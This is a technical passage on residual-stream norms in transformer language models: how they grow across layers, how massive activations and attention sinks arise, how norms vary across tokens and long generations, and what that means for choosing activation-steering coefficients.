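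The layers being compared also differ in ways other than norm. Each layer has its own steering direction, and the one at layer 24 may be better. The model has 32 layers, so a vector added at layer 16 can influence twice as many later layers as one added at layer 24. At layer 8, α = +4 made answers shorter instead of longer, and one would not expect a smaller norm to reverse the effect. The study did not test random vectors of the same norm, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from adding any vector of that size.

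An experiment by Turner and colleagues raises a similar problem for raw vectors. At layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, adding 10 times the difference between that layer's activations for "Anger" and "Calm" made completions angry. Adding the difference between the embeddings at layer 20 with the same coefficient had at most a very small effect. The difference from layer 2 worked better, but still less well than the one from layer 20. They conclude that much of a useful vector is built in the first two layers. But they found that the residual norm jumps between layers 0 and 2 and is much larger by layer 20, so the early vectors may also have been too short for the residual stream at layer 20. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would have distinguished between the two explanations.

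### The shrinking share of an injected vector

Norm growth also affects a steering vector after it is injected. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to a stream of norm 100. The vector's relative strength is 20%, and it turns the stream by 11.3°. If the stream then grows by 4.5% per layer and no later sublayer writes anything along the steering direction, after 30 layers the vector still has length 20, but the stream's norm is about 375. The vector's relative strength has fallen to about 5%, and it now turns the stream by only 3.1°.

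If growth is mostly built into the weights, a very large steering vector keeps more of its share of the stream's length, because later outputs do not become longer just because the stream did. In the same example, a steering vector of length 1,000 would still be about 94% as long as the whole stream 30 layers later. Vectors much longer than the stream have been used in practice. Turner and colleagues estimated that their anger vector, at its effective coefficient of 10, was nearly ten times as long as the stream they added it to.

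Other evidence from GPT-2 XL suggests that content does lose direct influence as it gets older. In one experiment, each sublayer received only what the most recent layers had written, without the older part of the stream. With the shortest window the loss was nearly 9, compared with about 3.1 in the normal model. It fell as the window became longer, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. Content more than 25 layers old therefore seems to matter fairly little as a direct input. (The result somewhat exaggerates how quickly old content fades, because a window of 25 layers leaves the first 25 layers of the model unaffected.)

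However, a steering vector can influence the output even if its own share of the residual stream becomes negligible. The next few sublayers receive it at nearly full relative strength, which changes their outputs. Those changes then alter the outputs of later sublayers, which are already scaled to the stream's larger norm. By the end of the model, most of the effect may come from these changed outputs.

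The wedding experiments support this view. Turner and colleagues added the vector at different layers of GPT-2 XL and counted wedding-related words. The vector already worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and became less effective after that. Later layers should have worked better if the vector's remaining share at the output mattered most. The best layer depends on the concept, though, and a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23.

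One can estimate how far later layers renew a concept's component by comparing its length with the residual norm at each depth. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues divide the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" difference by the norm of the stream for the prompt "I think you're", and the ratio falls throughout the model. They appear to compute the difference afresh at each layer, so the ratio does not track a vector injected once. It does indicate that later layers do not renew this difference as fast as the stream grows, even when the whole model has processed the two words. A raw difference vector with a constant coefficient would therefore get weaker relative to the stream at later layers, even if the vector itself got longer.

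The tense and aspect features, by contrast, grow at roughly the same rate as the norm. The difference may come from how the researchers measured each concept. "Anger" and "Calm" are different tokens, so their vectors differ greatly at the embedding, before any layer has added anything they share. Tense and aspect are properties of a whole sentence, and the model has to use them for each new verb, so later layers may keep adding them to the stream. An injected vector's share of the stream may likewise shrink faster for some concepts than for others.

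## Why some tokens have far larger norms than others

Residual norms also differ between tokens at the same layer, often by far more than between layers. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a norm tens or hundreds of times that of the tokens after it. Nearly all the extra norm comes from a few coordinates with enormous values, which researchers call massive activations.

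*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, under which a model has massive activations if the largest coordinate in its residual vectors exceeds 100 in absolute value and is at least 1,000 times the median. One such coordinate is enough to dominate the norm, making the vector roughly ten times as long as it would otherwise be if d = 4,096 and the ordinary coordinates follow a bell curve.

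### How a massive activation arises

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked the largest coordinates through several Llama and Qwen models. In the first layers, the tokens that later have massive activations have norms no larger than those of other tokens. Then the MLP in one or two early layers adds huge values to a few of their coordinates. This happens in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, the fourth and fifth of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

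The MLP in these models multiplies two projections of its input x, the normalized copy of the stream:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

The three W are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. For the tokens in question, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU has almost no effect in the layers that matter. The MLP then simply multiplies two linear functions of x, so each output coordinate is quadratic in x. In the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction t dominates the result:

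output ≈ λ (t · x)² ≈ λ d cos²θ

Here t has length 1, θ is the angle between x and t, and λ is a constant that is exceptionally large for these coordinates. The second form omits the learned gain, so x has length √d. Because the cosine is squared, a token whose cosine with t is 0.5 gets an output 625 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.02. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same t, which explains why they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

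The normalization step before the MLP also contributes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3 4B, where the massive activation appears at layer 7. Before that layer, the normalized copies of all tokens have similar lengths. At layer 7, the first token's normalized copy is much longer than the rest because its content is concentrated in coordinates with a large learned gain.

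In a toy case with four coordinates, the gains are 4, 1, 1 and 1. Before the gain, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) both have length 2. After it, the first has length 8 and the second still has length 2. If the MLP is quadratic, an input four times as long produces an output 16 times as long. Shi and colleagues conclude that the MLP is the main source of the massive activation and that the preceding normalization regulates the activation's size. This fits the account by Sun and colleagues, who fold the gain into the MLP's weight matrices.

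This kind of MLP makes the amplification efficient, but it isn't essential. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, varying one design choice at a time. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model. It still reached 688 when they replaced each MLP with a single linear layer, and 637 when they replaced each MLP with attention. The last two models built up the large values over several layers.

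### How the values persist, and how they disappear

Once the values are in the stream, the residual connection carries them forward. In the middle layers, the updates that later sublayers add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. The first token's norm therefore stays nearly flat while other tokens' norms keep growing, so the ratio between them shrinks with depth. If ordinary norms grow by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, a first token with 100 times the norm of other tokens has only about 41 times their norm 20 layers later.

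Near the end of the model, one or a few sublayers remove the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 31 does this. Cancelling old content is usually difficult for a sublayer, but it is probably easier here because massive activations have nearly the same values in every prompt. Training can therefore fit a fixed output to cancel them.

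To test how constant these values are, Owen and colleagues replaced massive activations with their averages over 100 samples of text. Perplexity hardly changed in nearly all the models they tested. On Wikipedia text, setting the values to zero instead raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.1 to almost 9,000, but that of Gemma 2 9B only from 6.4 to 7.1. Llama 2 7B evidently depends much more than Gemma 2 9B on having a large, fixed value in these coordinates.

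Massive activations also shrink the rest of a token's content after normalization. If a token in a model with d = 4,096 has one coordinate of 2,000 and other content of length 50, normalization scales the whole vector to length 64 and the other content to about 1.6. Without the massive activation, that content would have length 64. Two tokens with massive activations therefore give the next sublayer almost the same input, even if they are different words. Sun and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between such tokens in Llama 2 7B, although their vectors had differed before the massive activations appeared.

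### Why the first token and some delimiters trigger it

In the language models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are therefore always 1, and attention applies a fixed linear map to its normalized vector. Sun and colleagues argue that this map consistently moves the first token towards the direction t that triggers the MLP. Later tokens receive a mixture of content from other tokens, and most of them end up far from t.

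One test of whether position matters more than the word was to place each vocabulary item at the start of a prompt. More than 98% of the items developed massive activations there in all seven Llama and Qwen models, but they rarely did at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their initial random values.

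Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations in the middle of a text. According to Sun and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the learned gains of the early normalization steps, so their normalized copies are unusually long. As a result, in many attention heads a delimiter attends mostly to itself, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself. The same fixed map then moves the delimiter towards t.

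In some models, massive activations can occur at more kinds of tokens. Earlier research had also found them at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Owen and colleagues found them at content words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models. Excluding the first token from a calculation therefore removes the most predictable outlier, but others may remain.

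### Gemma and the beginning-of-sequence token

In many models, a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token goes before every text. In Llama models the BOS token usually comes first, but an ordinary word in that position also triggers massive activations. Qwen3 has no BOS token, but its first token also has massive activations.

Gemma depends much more on the BOS token itself. Owen and colleagues ran Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with and without it, and found massive activations only when it was present. Gemma 3 models had them in both cases, but much smaller ones without the BOS token. Perplexity was also worse without it in every Gemma model. Two steering experiments on the same Gemma model can therefore have very different norms at the first position if only one script adds the BOS token.

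In Llama and Qwen, the values appear abruptly and then stay level, while in Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models they rise from layer to layer. Owen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's output normalization may explain the difference. Gemma 2 2B has d = 2,304, so no coordinate of a normalized output can exceed 48 before the gain is applied. The gain on its main outlier coordinate is typically about 6, which limits each sublayer's contribution there to roughly 288. A value of 3,000 would then take at least 11 sublayers to build up.

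The learned gain determines how strict this limit is. Gemma 3's activations can exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can represent, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models at higher precision. OLMo 2 7B also normalizes sublayer outputs, but they found no massive activations in it. Output normalization alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model has tokens with extreme norms.

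### The dispute over attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which means that later tokens give them a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It gives an earlier token more weight if that token's key matches the current token's query, then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights. The weights must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. If most of the weight then goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the result.

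Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has a residual vector with a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but keys and values with much smaller norms. It attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, no attention sinks appeared.

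Massive activations could cause sinks by giving the first token a nearly constant normalized vector. Its keys are then nearly constant too, and a head can learn queries that match them in any prompt. Shi and colleagues argue that sinks do result from massive activations. In Qwen3 4B, strong sinks appear in the layer after the massive activation. When the researchers masked the highest-gain coordinates of the first token's attention input, the sinks weakened.

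However, this masking changes the direction of the attention input, and that direction determines whether a key matches a query. The experiment therefore shows that sinks depend on what the first token's vector contains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the vector's norm.

Sun and colleagues argue instead that the two phenomena usually occur together because of common design choices, and that neither requires the other. Their evidence comes from the models they trained from scratch. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are across attention heads.

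| Training variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sublayer outputs also normalized | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Learned gate on attention, per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

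The second and third variants have plenty of sinks despite much smaller activations, so sinks don't require massive activations. The last variant has far fewer sinks than the standard model, but its largest activation is ten times as large. All five models predict text about equally well.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes the reverse causal order, with attention sinks leading to massive activations, at least during training. If many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients add up at its value vector. Massive activations may be a response to this build-up, since longer vectors pass back smaller gradients. The paper tests the idea by multiplying each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), where C is a positive constant. Sinks have short value vectors, so this greatly reduces the gradient there but has little effect on the output, to which those vectors contributed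 little. Models trained this way kept their sinks, while the first token's norm fell.

That is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, but the models had only about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. The last row of the table also fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, because fewer sinks should mean less pressure towards massive activations. The sink ratio doesn't measure gradients, though, so the remaining sinks could still concentrate a lot of gradient. The paper objects that separating the two phenomena by changing the architecture doesn't explain why standard models learn both.

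*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that attention sinks and massive activations both prevent attention from mixing tokens too much. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between sinks and ordinary tokens. In the paper's experiments, removing the sink's value vector restored the sink even when massive activations were fully suppressed.

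These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because massive activations may well help produce sinks in a trained Llama model even if sinks helped cause those activations during training. The best-supported conclusion is that sinks can exist without massive activations, as they do in several models with different designs. An attention sink therefore doesn't necessarily have a large norm, so researchers have to measure the norm directly.

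### How much prompt-token norms vary

Aparin and Gaintseva also measured residual norms in the seven models they steered, again three-quarters of the way up, using ten collections of text that included news, questions, stories, scientific papers and code. They report the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. The table gives the average CV over the ten collections and, for the last token, also the lowest and highest CV in any one collection.

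| Model | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Range for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 140% | 8.0% | 5.2–13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 126% | 8.8% | 5.0–14.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 365% | 6.0% | 4.5–9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 150% | 8.8% | 4.5–13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 479% | 7.2% | 4.7–9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 221% | 7.7% | 4.7–9.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 100% | 53% | 17–88% |

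In the Llama and Qwen models, the CV is 14 to 67 times as high for all prompt tokens as for the last one. A single early token can account for a gap of this size. Suppose a prompt has n tokens, and the first has a norm R times that of the others, which are all equally long. Then

CV = (R − 1) √(n − 1) / (n + R − 1)

With n = 100, the CV reaches 140% if the first token is about 17 times as long as the rest, and 479% if it is about 94 times as long. The other 99 tokens don't vary at all in this example. (These ratios aren't estimates for the real models, because actual prompts differ in length and may contain other outliers.)

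The measurements by position support this explanation. In Llama and Qwen, the first token's norms differ clearly from the rest, and the CV stabilizes after the first few positions. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled tokens from the start of the prompt, the early tokens dominated the result, and adding more later tokens diluted their effect.

The last-token figures may somewhat understate how much ordinary tokens vary, because the prompts in some collections may end in similar ways. That could be why the CV is low for biomedical questions (5.2% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and higher for news articles (13.2%). Even so, the overall pattern for Llama and Qwen changes only slightly with the choice of text.

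In Gemma 2 9B, the first token explains much less of the variation in norms, because the last token's norm also varies widely. The coefficient of variation of the last token's norm is 17% for biomedical questions but 88% for scientific papers, compared with only 6.7% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to Gemma's normalization of sublayer outputs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the normalization, and Gemma 2 9B is the only model of this design in their study.

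The difference matters for steering even if a researcher adds the vector only at the last prompt token. With a CV of 8%, the relative strength of a constant vector differs by a factor of about 1.2 between a norm one standard deviation below the mean and a norm one standard deviation above it, and with a CV of 53% the factor is about 3.3.

### What the outliers do to a constant steering vector

Adding a constant vector barely changes the direction of a first token with massive activations, so in practice that token stays unsteered. This probably does little harm. Other tokens attend heavily to the first token but copy very little from it because its value vectors are so short, so little of the concept would reach them even if the first token were steered successfully.

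Turning the first token's residual vector could do more damage than leaving it alone, at least in models like Llama 2 that rely on that token's massive activations. Unsteered delimiters and content words could matter more, since they can occur anywhere in the text. Aparin and Gaintseva did not compare steering with and without the first token, so we can't tell from their measurements how much leaving it unsteered affects the output.

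The outliers cause a more practical problem when researchers use an average norm to choose the coefficient. Suppose the first token has norm 2,000 and all the others have norm 50, and a researcher wants to add a perpendicular vector 40% as long as a typical token. The right coefficient for a unit vector is 20, which turns an ordinary token by 21.8°. If the researcher instead takes 40% of the mean norm over all prompt tokens, the result depends on the length of the prompt:

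| Tokens in the prompt | Mean norm | CV | Coefficient at 40% of the mean | Turn of an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 147.5 | 288% | 59 | 49.7° |
| 100 | 69.5 | 279% | 27.8 | 29.1° |
| 1,000 | 52.0 | 119% | 20.8 | 22.6° |

With 20-token prompts, the coefficient is almost three times too large for the ordinary tokens and still far too small to change the direction of the first token's vector much. Using the root mean square of the norms would be worse, because squaring gives outliers even more weight. At 100 tokens, the root mean square is 206, more than four times the typical norm.

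Methods that scale the steering vector to the model's average norm, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* does, are therefore sensitive to which tokens the average includes. Leaving out the first token solves most of the problem in Llama and Qwen. Using the median, which is 50 in every row of the table, also protects against a few delimiters with massive activations. Neither remedy is enough for Gemma 2 9B, where the other tokens' norms vary so much that no single number describes them well.

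Massive activations can also distort the steering vector itself if a researcher averages residual vectors over every token of each example. In an 80-token example, a first token with norm 2,000 adds a component of norm 25 to the average, but in a 100-token example it adds only 20. If the positive examples have 80 tokens and the negative ones have 100, the difference of means contains a component of norm 5 that reflects only the difference in token count. Researchers can avoid this by reading the vector at a single later position, as Panickssery and colleagues do with the answer letter.

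## Norms over long contexts and long generations

A steering coefficient that works on a short answer has the same relative strength in a long one only if the residual norm of ordinary tokens stays roughly constant. A theoretical reason to expect the norm to fall is that attention averages over more tokens as the text grows.

### Why attention outputs could shrink with length

Suppose an attention head weights T tokens equally, and their value vectors have length s and point in independent random directions. Most of their content then cancels in the head's output o, which is their average. Its expected squared length is

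E‖o‖² = s²/T

The output is therefore about s/√T long, which is s/10 after 100 tokens and s/100 after 10,000.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, prove a related result that allows unequal attention weights. They fix one query and one coordinate of the head's output, draw N tokens independently from a finite vocabulary, and assume that the value vectors average to zero. The variance of that coordinate over possible sequences then goes to zero as N grows. This holds even with unequal weights because a finite vocabulary limits how much more weight one token can get than another, so each token's weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

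In a test of Llama 3.2 1B with 100 sequences at each length, the standard deviation of one coordinate in the first layer fell roughly as 1/√N for random tokens with the model's position information switched off, as the simple calculation predicts. It also fell clearly for random tokens with position information and for real sentences, although those cases violate the proof's assumptions.

Muhtar and colleagues derive the 1/T law for even attention over independent values, to help explain why longer training texts reduce variance. Their evidence comes from separate models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on texts with maximum lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens. The models trained on longer texts took fewer steps, to keep total computation equal. The comparison doesn't measure how the norm changes between the 100th and the 8,000th token of one text.

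### Why the residual norm need not follow

The independence assumption matters most. The tokens of a real text share a language, a topic and a style, so their value vectors probably have something in common. If the average dot product between two of them is ρs², the squared length of the average becomes

E‖o‖² = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T)

With ρ = 0, this is the 1/T law. With ρ = 0.1, the output's length falls only 4%, from 0.33s after 100 tokens to 0.32s after 10,000, because the shared part doesn't cancel however many tokens the head averages.

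Real attention is also uneven. A head that attends only to the last 200 tokens averages over the same number of tokens at position 10,000 as at position 200. If a head puts half its weight on one relevant token, its output norm is at least about half the norm of that token's value vector, however long the text is. Muhtar and colleagues argue that attention becomes more concentrated in longer texts, partly because common position encodings favour certain distances. When they tested their models on 8,192-token texts, the ones trained on longer texts had more attention weights below one in a million, which is about 1/120 of the weight each token would get if attention were perfectly even.

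The measurement in Llama 3.2 1B doesn't contradict this, because it tracks how one coordinate varies between texts. If that coordinate settles at 3 in every long text, its variance is close to zero, but it still contributes to the norm of the output.

Li and colleagues measured the variance across the coordinates of a toy transformer's attention output vector, a rough measure of its length, and found that it fell as the input got longer. They trained the model on inputs of up to 16 items and tested it on up to 16,384. Applying LayerNorm to the attention output raised accuracy on a lookup task with 4,096 items from 38.7% to 44.1%, so the shrinking output probably did some harm. But the model had one layer, one head and no residual connection, so the smaller attention output went straight to the MLP.

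In an ordinary transformer, the attention output is added to a stream that also contains the embedding and the MLP outputs. Suppose a stream of norm 50 consists of an attention part of length 30 and a perpendicular remainder of length 40. If the attention part shrinks tenfold, the norm falls by 20%, to √(40² + 3²) ≈ 40.1. A steering vector of length 20, perpendicular to the stream, would then turn it by 26.5° instead of 21.8°. The effect would probably be smaller in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, because they normalize the attention output before adding it to the stream.

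Even the pure 1/T law predicts little drift within one answer if the prompt is long. Generating 1,000 tokens after a 10,000-token prompt would shorten the attention outputs by only about 5%. The law matters more for a researcher who chooses a coefficient on 100-token prompts and then uses it on 10,000-token documents.

### What happens to norms during generation

Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms by position in the same seven models, treating generated tokens separately from prompt tokens. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the mean norm at each layer was nearly constant across generated positions. Norms also varied only moderately between tokens, since generated text lacks the first token, whose norm dominates the prompt measurements in Llama and Qwen.

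The table gives the coefficient of variation for generated tokens three-quarters of the way up each instruction-tuned model. The last two columns are calculated from these figures using the geometry, assuming a constant vector 40% as long as the mean norm and tokens with a concept score of zero. At the mean norm, this vector turns the stream by 21.8°.

| Model | CV, generated tokens | Turn, norm one standard deviation above the mean | Turn, norm one standard deviation below the mean |
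|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 11.0% | 19.8° | 24.2° |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 19.6° | 24.6° |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 13.7% | 19.4° | 24.9° |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 15.4% | 19.1° | 25.3° |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 15.7% | 19.1° | 25.4° |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 21.1% | 18.3° | 26.9° |

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, a token with a norm 12.5% above the mean has a relative strength of 0.4/1.125 ≈ 0.36, and one with a norm 12.5% below it has a relative strength of 0.4/0.875 ≈ 0.46. If the norms follow a bell curve, the vector turns about two-thirds of generated tokens by between 19.6° and 24.6°, and about 95% by between 17.7° and 28.1°. Considering norms alone, a constant vector therefore acts fairly evenly during generation in these models. Even in Gemma 2 9B, where last-token norms vary widely between prompts, norms vary much less during generation.

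The CV also limits how much the norm can have drifted. If the norm of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell in a straight line over the generated text, with no other variation, a CV of 12.5% would mean a total fall of about 36%. The norm also varies between tokens for other reasons, so the real drift must be smaller, which fits the nearly flat averages.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, with a CV of 89.6%. Aparin and Gaintseva describe its norms as less stable when it generates freely, especially in later layers, but don't identify a cause. A few tokens with massive activations could produce a CV this high. If one token in a thousand had 30 times the norm of the others, and the others all had equal norms, the CV would be 89%. A constant vector would still act evenly on nearly every token. If the variation is spread over many tokens instead, a constant vector would act very unevenly.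 We can't tell from the CV alone which is the case.

The flat averages are also weaker evidence about long answers than they seem. Aparin and Gaintseva don't say how many tokens they generated when measuring norms, and their steering tests used only 128. If the norm measurement used a similar length after a 100-token prompt, the attention outputs would shrink by about a third under the 1/T law. In the example with an attention part of 30 and a remainder of 40, that would lower the residual norm by only 11%. The norm could therefore look flat over that range and still change more over thousands of tokens.

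### Does steering fade over a long answer?

An indirect way to look for drift is to check whether the effect of steering changes from the beginning of an answer to the end. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) did this for reasoning models, which write long solutions and often stop to check them. The method adds a vector at paragraph breaks to make the model continue its solution instead of starting another check. Most checks start with a word like "Wait" or "Hmm", so it is easy to count how often the method succeeds.

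In the position test, Qwen3 1.7B wrote up to 6,144 tokens for each of 120 maths questions, mostly at grade-school level. A control added a random vector of the same norm at the same places. The table gives the share of paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt.

| Paragraph in the answer | No steering | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
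| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed at least 99% of these paragraphs at every position, so its effect didn't fade. The answers didn't deteriorate in other obvious ways. Paragraphs stayed about the same length, and the text became less repetitive towards the end. The unsteered baseline in the first column is useful because the model expresses much more doubt later in an answer than at the start. With a weaker vector, doubt could also rise over the answer, and without the baseline this would look like the steering effect fading.

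But we can't tell from this test whether the effect of a fixed-size vector would fade, because VERS scales its vector to each token's residual norm. If the norm doubled during an answer, the vector would double too, and its relative strength would stay the same.

The vector in this test was also as long as the stream, probably much longer than necessary. In a separate comparison on 400 harder questions, Vitenko found that halving the strength lowered the share of doubt paragraphs removed from 89.9% to only 83.0%. A vector this strong could therefore lose half its relative strength over an answer with little visible effect. A weaker vector would be more sensitive to such a loss. On another set of questions, full strength removed 89% of doubt paragraphs, but a quarter of that strength removed 52%.

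Paragraph breaks make up about 3–5% of the tokens in these answers, so the 50th paragraph comes after only about 1,000 to 1,700 tokens.

Some evidence suggests that a constant coefficient can also remain effective throughout an answer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 9B Instruct to write entirely in lower case without telling it to. The unsteered model never did so. With a difference-of-means vector and a constant coefficient, 95.6% of responses passed a test that required the whole response to be in lower case, which suggests that the effect rarely disappeared before the end. However, lower-case text earlier in a response makes more lower-case text likely, so the model may have needed less steering as the response went on.

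### Coefficients that decay on purpose

Xie found the opposite problem on maths questions, where a constant coefficient had too strong an effect later in the answer. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, each with its own direction. One feature encouraged Gemma 2 2B to reason step by step and start its answer with "Since". With a constant coefficient of 600, the model repeated "Since" over and over. A coefficient of 200 preserved some accuracy but still gave poor results.

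Xie's solution was to reduce the coefficient with each generated token:

α_t = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here t counts generated tokens from zero, and ω and k determine how fast the coefficient falls. On one set of grade-school problems with Gemma 2 9B, α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3 gave the best accuracy. With these values, the coefficient is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third, 9 at the sixth and below 2 by the eleventh. Slower decay, with k = 1 or 2, gave lower accuracy.

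This decay is much too fast to be a correction for norm drift. The residual norm would have to fall by a factor of more than 200 within ten tokens to justify it, and nothing in the measurements from generated text suggests that. More likely, the vector is needed only to start the answer in the right way. A vector strong enough to produce "Since" at the first token will tend to produce it again at the second, even if both tokens have the same norm.

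The accuracy figures support this explanation. On the same set of problems, decaying steering raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 22.4% to 52.2%, counting any answer that contained the right number. Adding the word "to" to the prompt, without steering, reached 51.6%. Xie also kept the coefficient constant for formatting tasks such as lower-case text, where the behaviour must last for the whole response. Whether a coefficient should decay therefore depends on the task, and the success of a decaying schedule is not evidence that norms drift.

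### Telling norm drift from other causes

Steering can fade or build up over a long answer for several reasons besides the norm. The most obvious is that the steered model's own text becomes part of its context, so once it has written a few sentences in a certain style, it tends to continue in that style. Xie's decaying vector relies on this, since the vector is nearly gone after a dozen tokens and the model still solves the problem step by step.

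As the text begins to express the steered concept, the activations of later tokens may also start out closer to the steering direction. Adding the same vector then rotates them less, so the vector would seem to weaken even though their norm hadn't changed.

A third cause is the attention cache, where the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In the layers after the steered one, these keys and values come from steered states, so every later token that attends to them receives some of the steering vector indirectly.

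The averaging argument suggests that the effect of steering could build up over a long context. Suppose each value vector has an independent part of length s and a steering part of length 0.1s, which is the same for every token. Even attention over 100 tokens shrinks the independent part to 0.1s but leaves the steering part unchanged, so the two are equally long. Over 10,000 tokens, the steering part is ten times as long as the independent part. The effect is smaller if the values also share other content, because averaging doesn't shrink that content either. With ρ = 0.1, the shared content has length 0.32s, so the steering part stays at about a third of its length.

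Steering only a few tokens should weaken the effect greatly. If the researcher adds the vector to 4% of the tokens, the steering part of the average is 0.004s. Vitenko suggests that this is also why VERS shows no build-up, and cites work by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in which edits at every token accumulated in the cache and made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

Vitenko also tested the cache directly by running 789 answers that the model had written under steering (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. The text was identical in both runs, so any difference must have come from the vector. Right after a steered paragraph break, the typical token's probability changed by a factor of nearly 800. For the remaining tokens, which the vector could affect only through the cache, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less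 than about 20%.

That is good evidence against a large build-up in this model, at least when steering affects only paragraph breaks. It doesn't rule out small effects, since the other 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer, and one different word can sometimes change the course of a solution. The result also may not apply to methods that add a vector at every token.

The same kind of replay could isolate norm drift. A researcher could run a fixed long text twice, once with a constant vector and once with a vector scaled to each token's norm, keeping the average strength equal. The cached states would be similar in both runs, so if the constant vector's immediate effect changed with position and the scaled vector's effect did not, the norm would be the likely cause. Neither Vitenko nor Xie made this comparison, but recording the residual norm at each position of the unsteered text would show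 whether there is any drift to correct.

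## From too weak to destructive: what the model's output shows

A small steering coefficient barely changes what a model writes. A larger one makes the target concept appear, and beyond some point the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this progression in a simplified model and then looked for it in eleven real language models.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no attention, MLPs or normalization. It stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every next token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so these probabilities match the training data exactly. They treat a concept as a set of tokens that are more likely after contexts about that concept.

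Steering adds αv to h, where v is the difference of means. Everything before the softmax is linear, so the addition raises the score of token z by α times a fixed number, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out:

M(z) = (average log p(z) over the positive contexts) − (average log p(z) over the negative contexts)

This number is the token's log-odds. The steered probability is then

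p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Its derivative with respect to α is p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄), where M̄ is the average log-odds under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above this average. But steering moves probability to tokens with high log-odds, so M̄ rises with α and eventually overtakes nearly every token. Most probabilities therefore rise to a peak and then fall. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds keep rising.

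Suppose the concept is joy, "ecstatic" has log-odds of 2, "happy" has 1, and all other tokens have 0. In a context where joy is unlikely, the formula gives:

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | All other tokens | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
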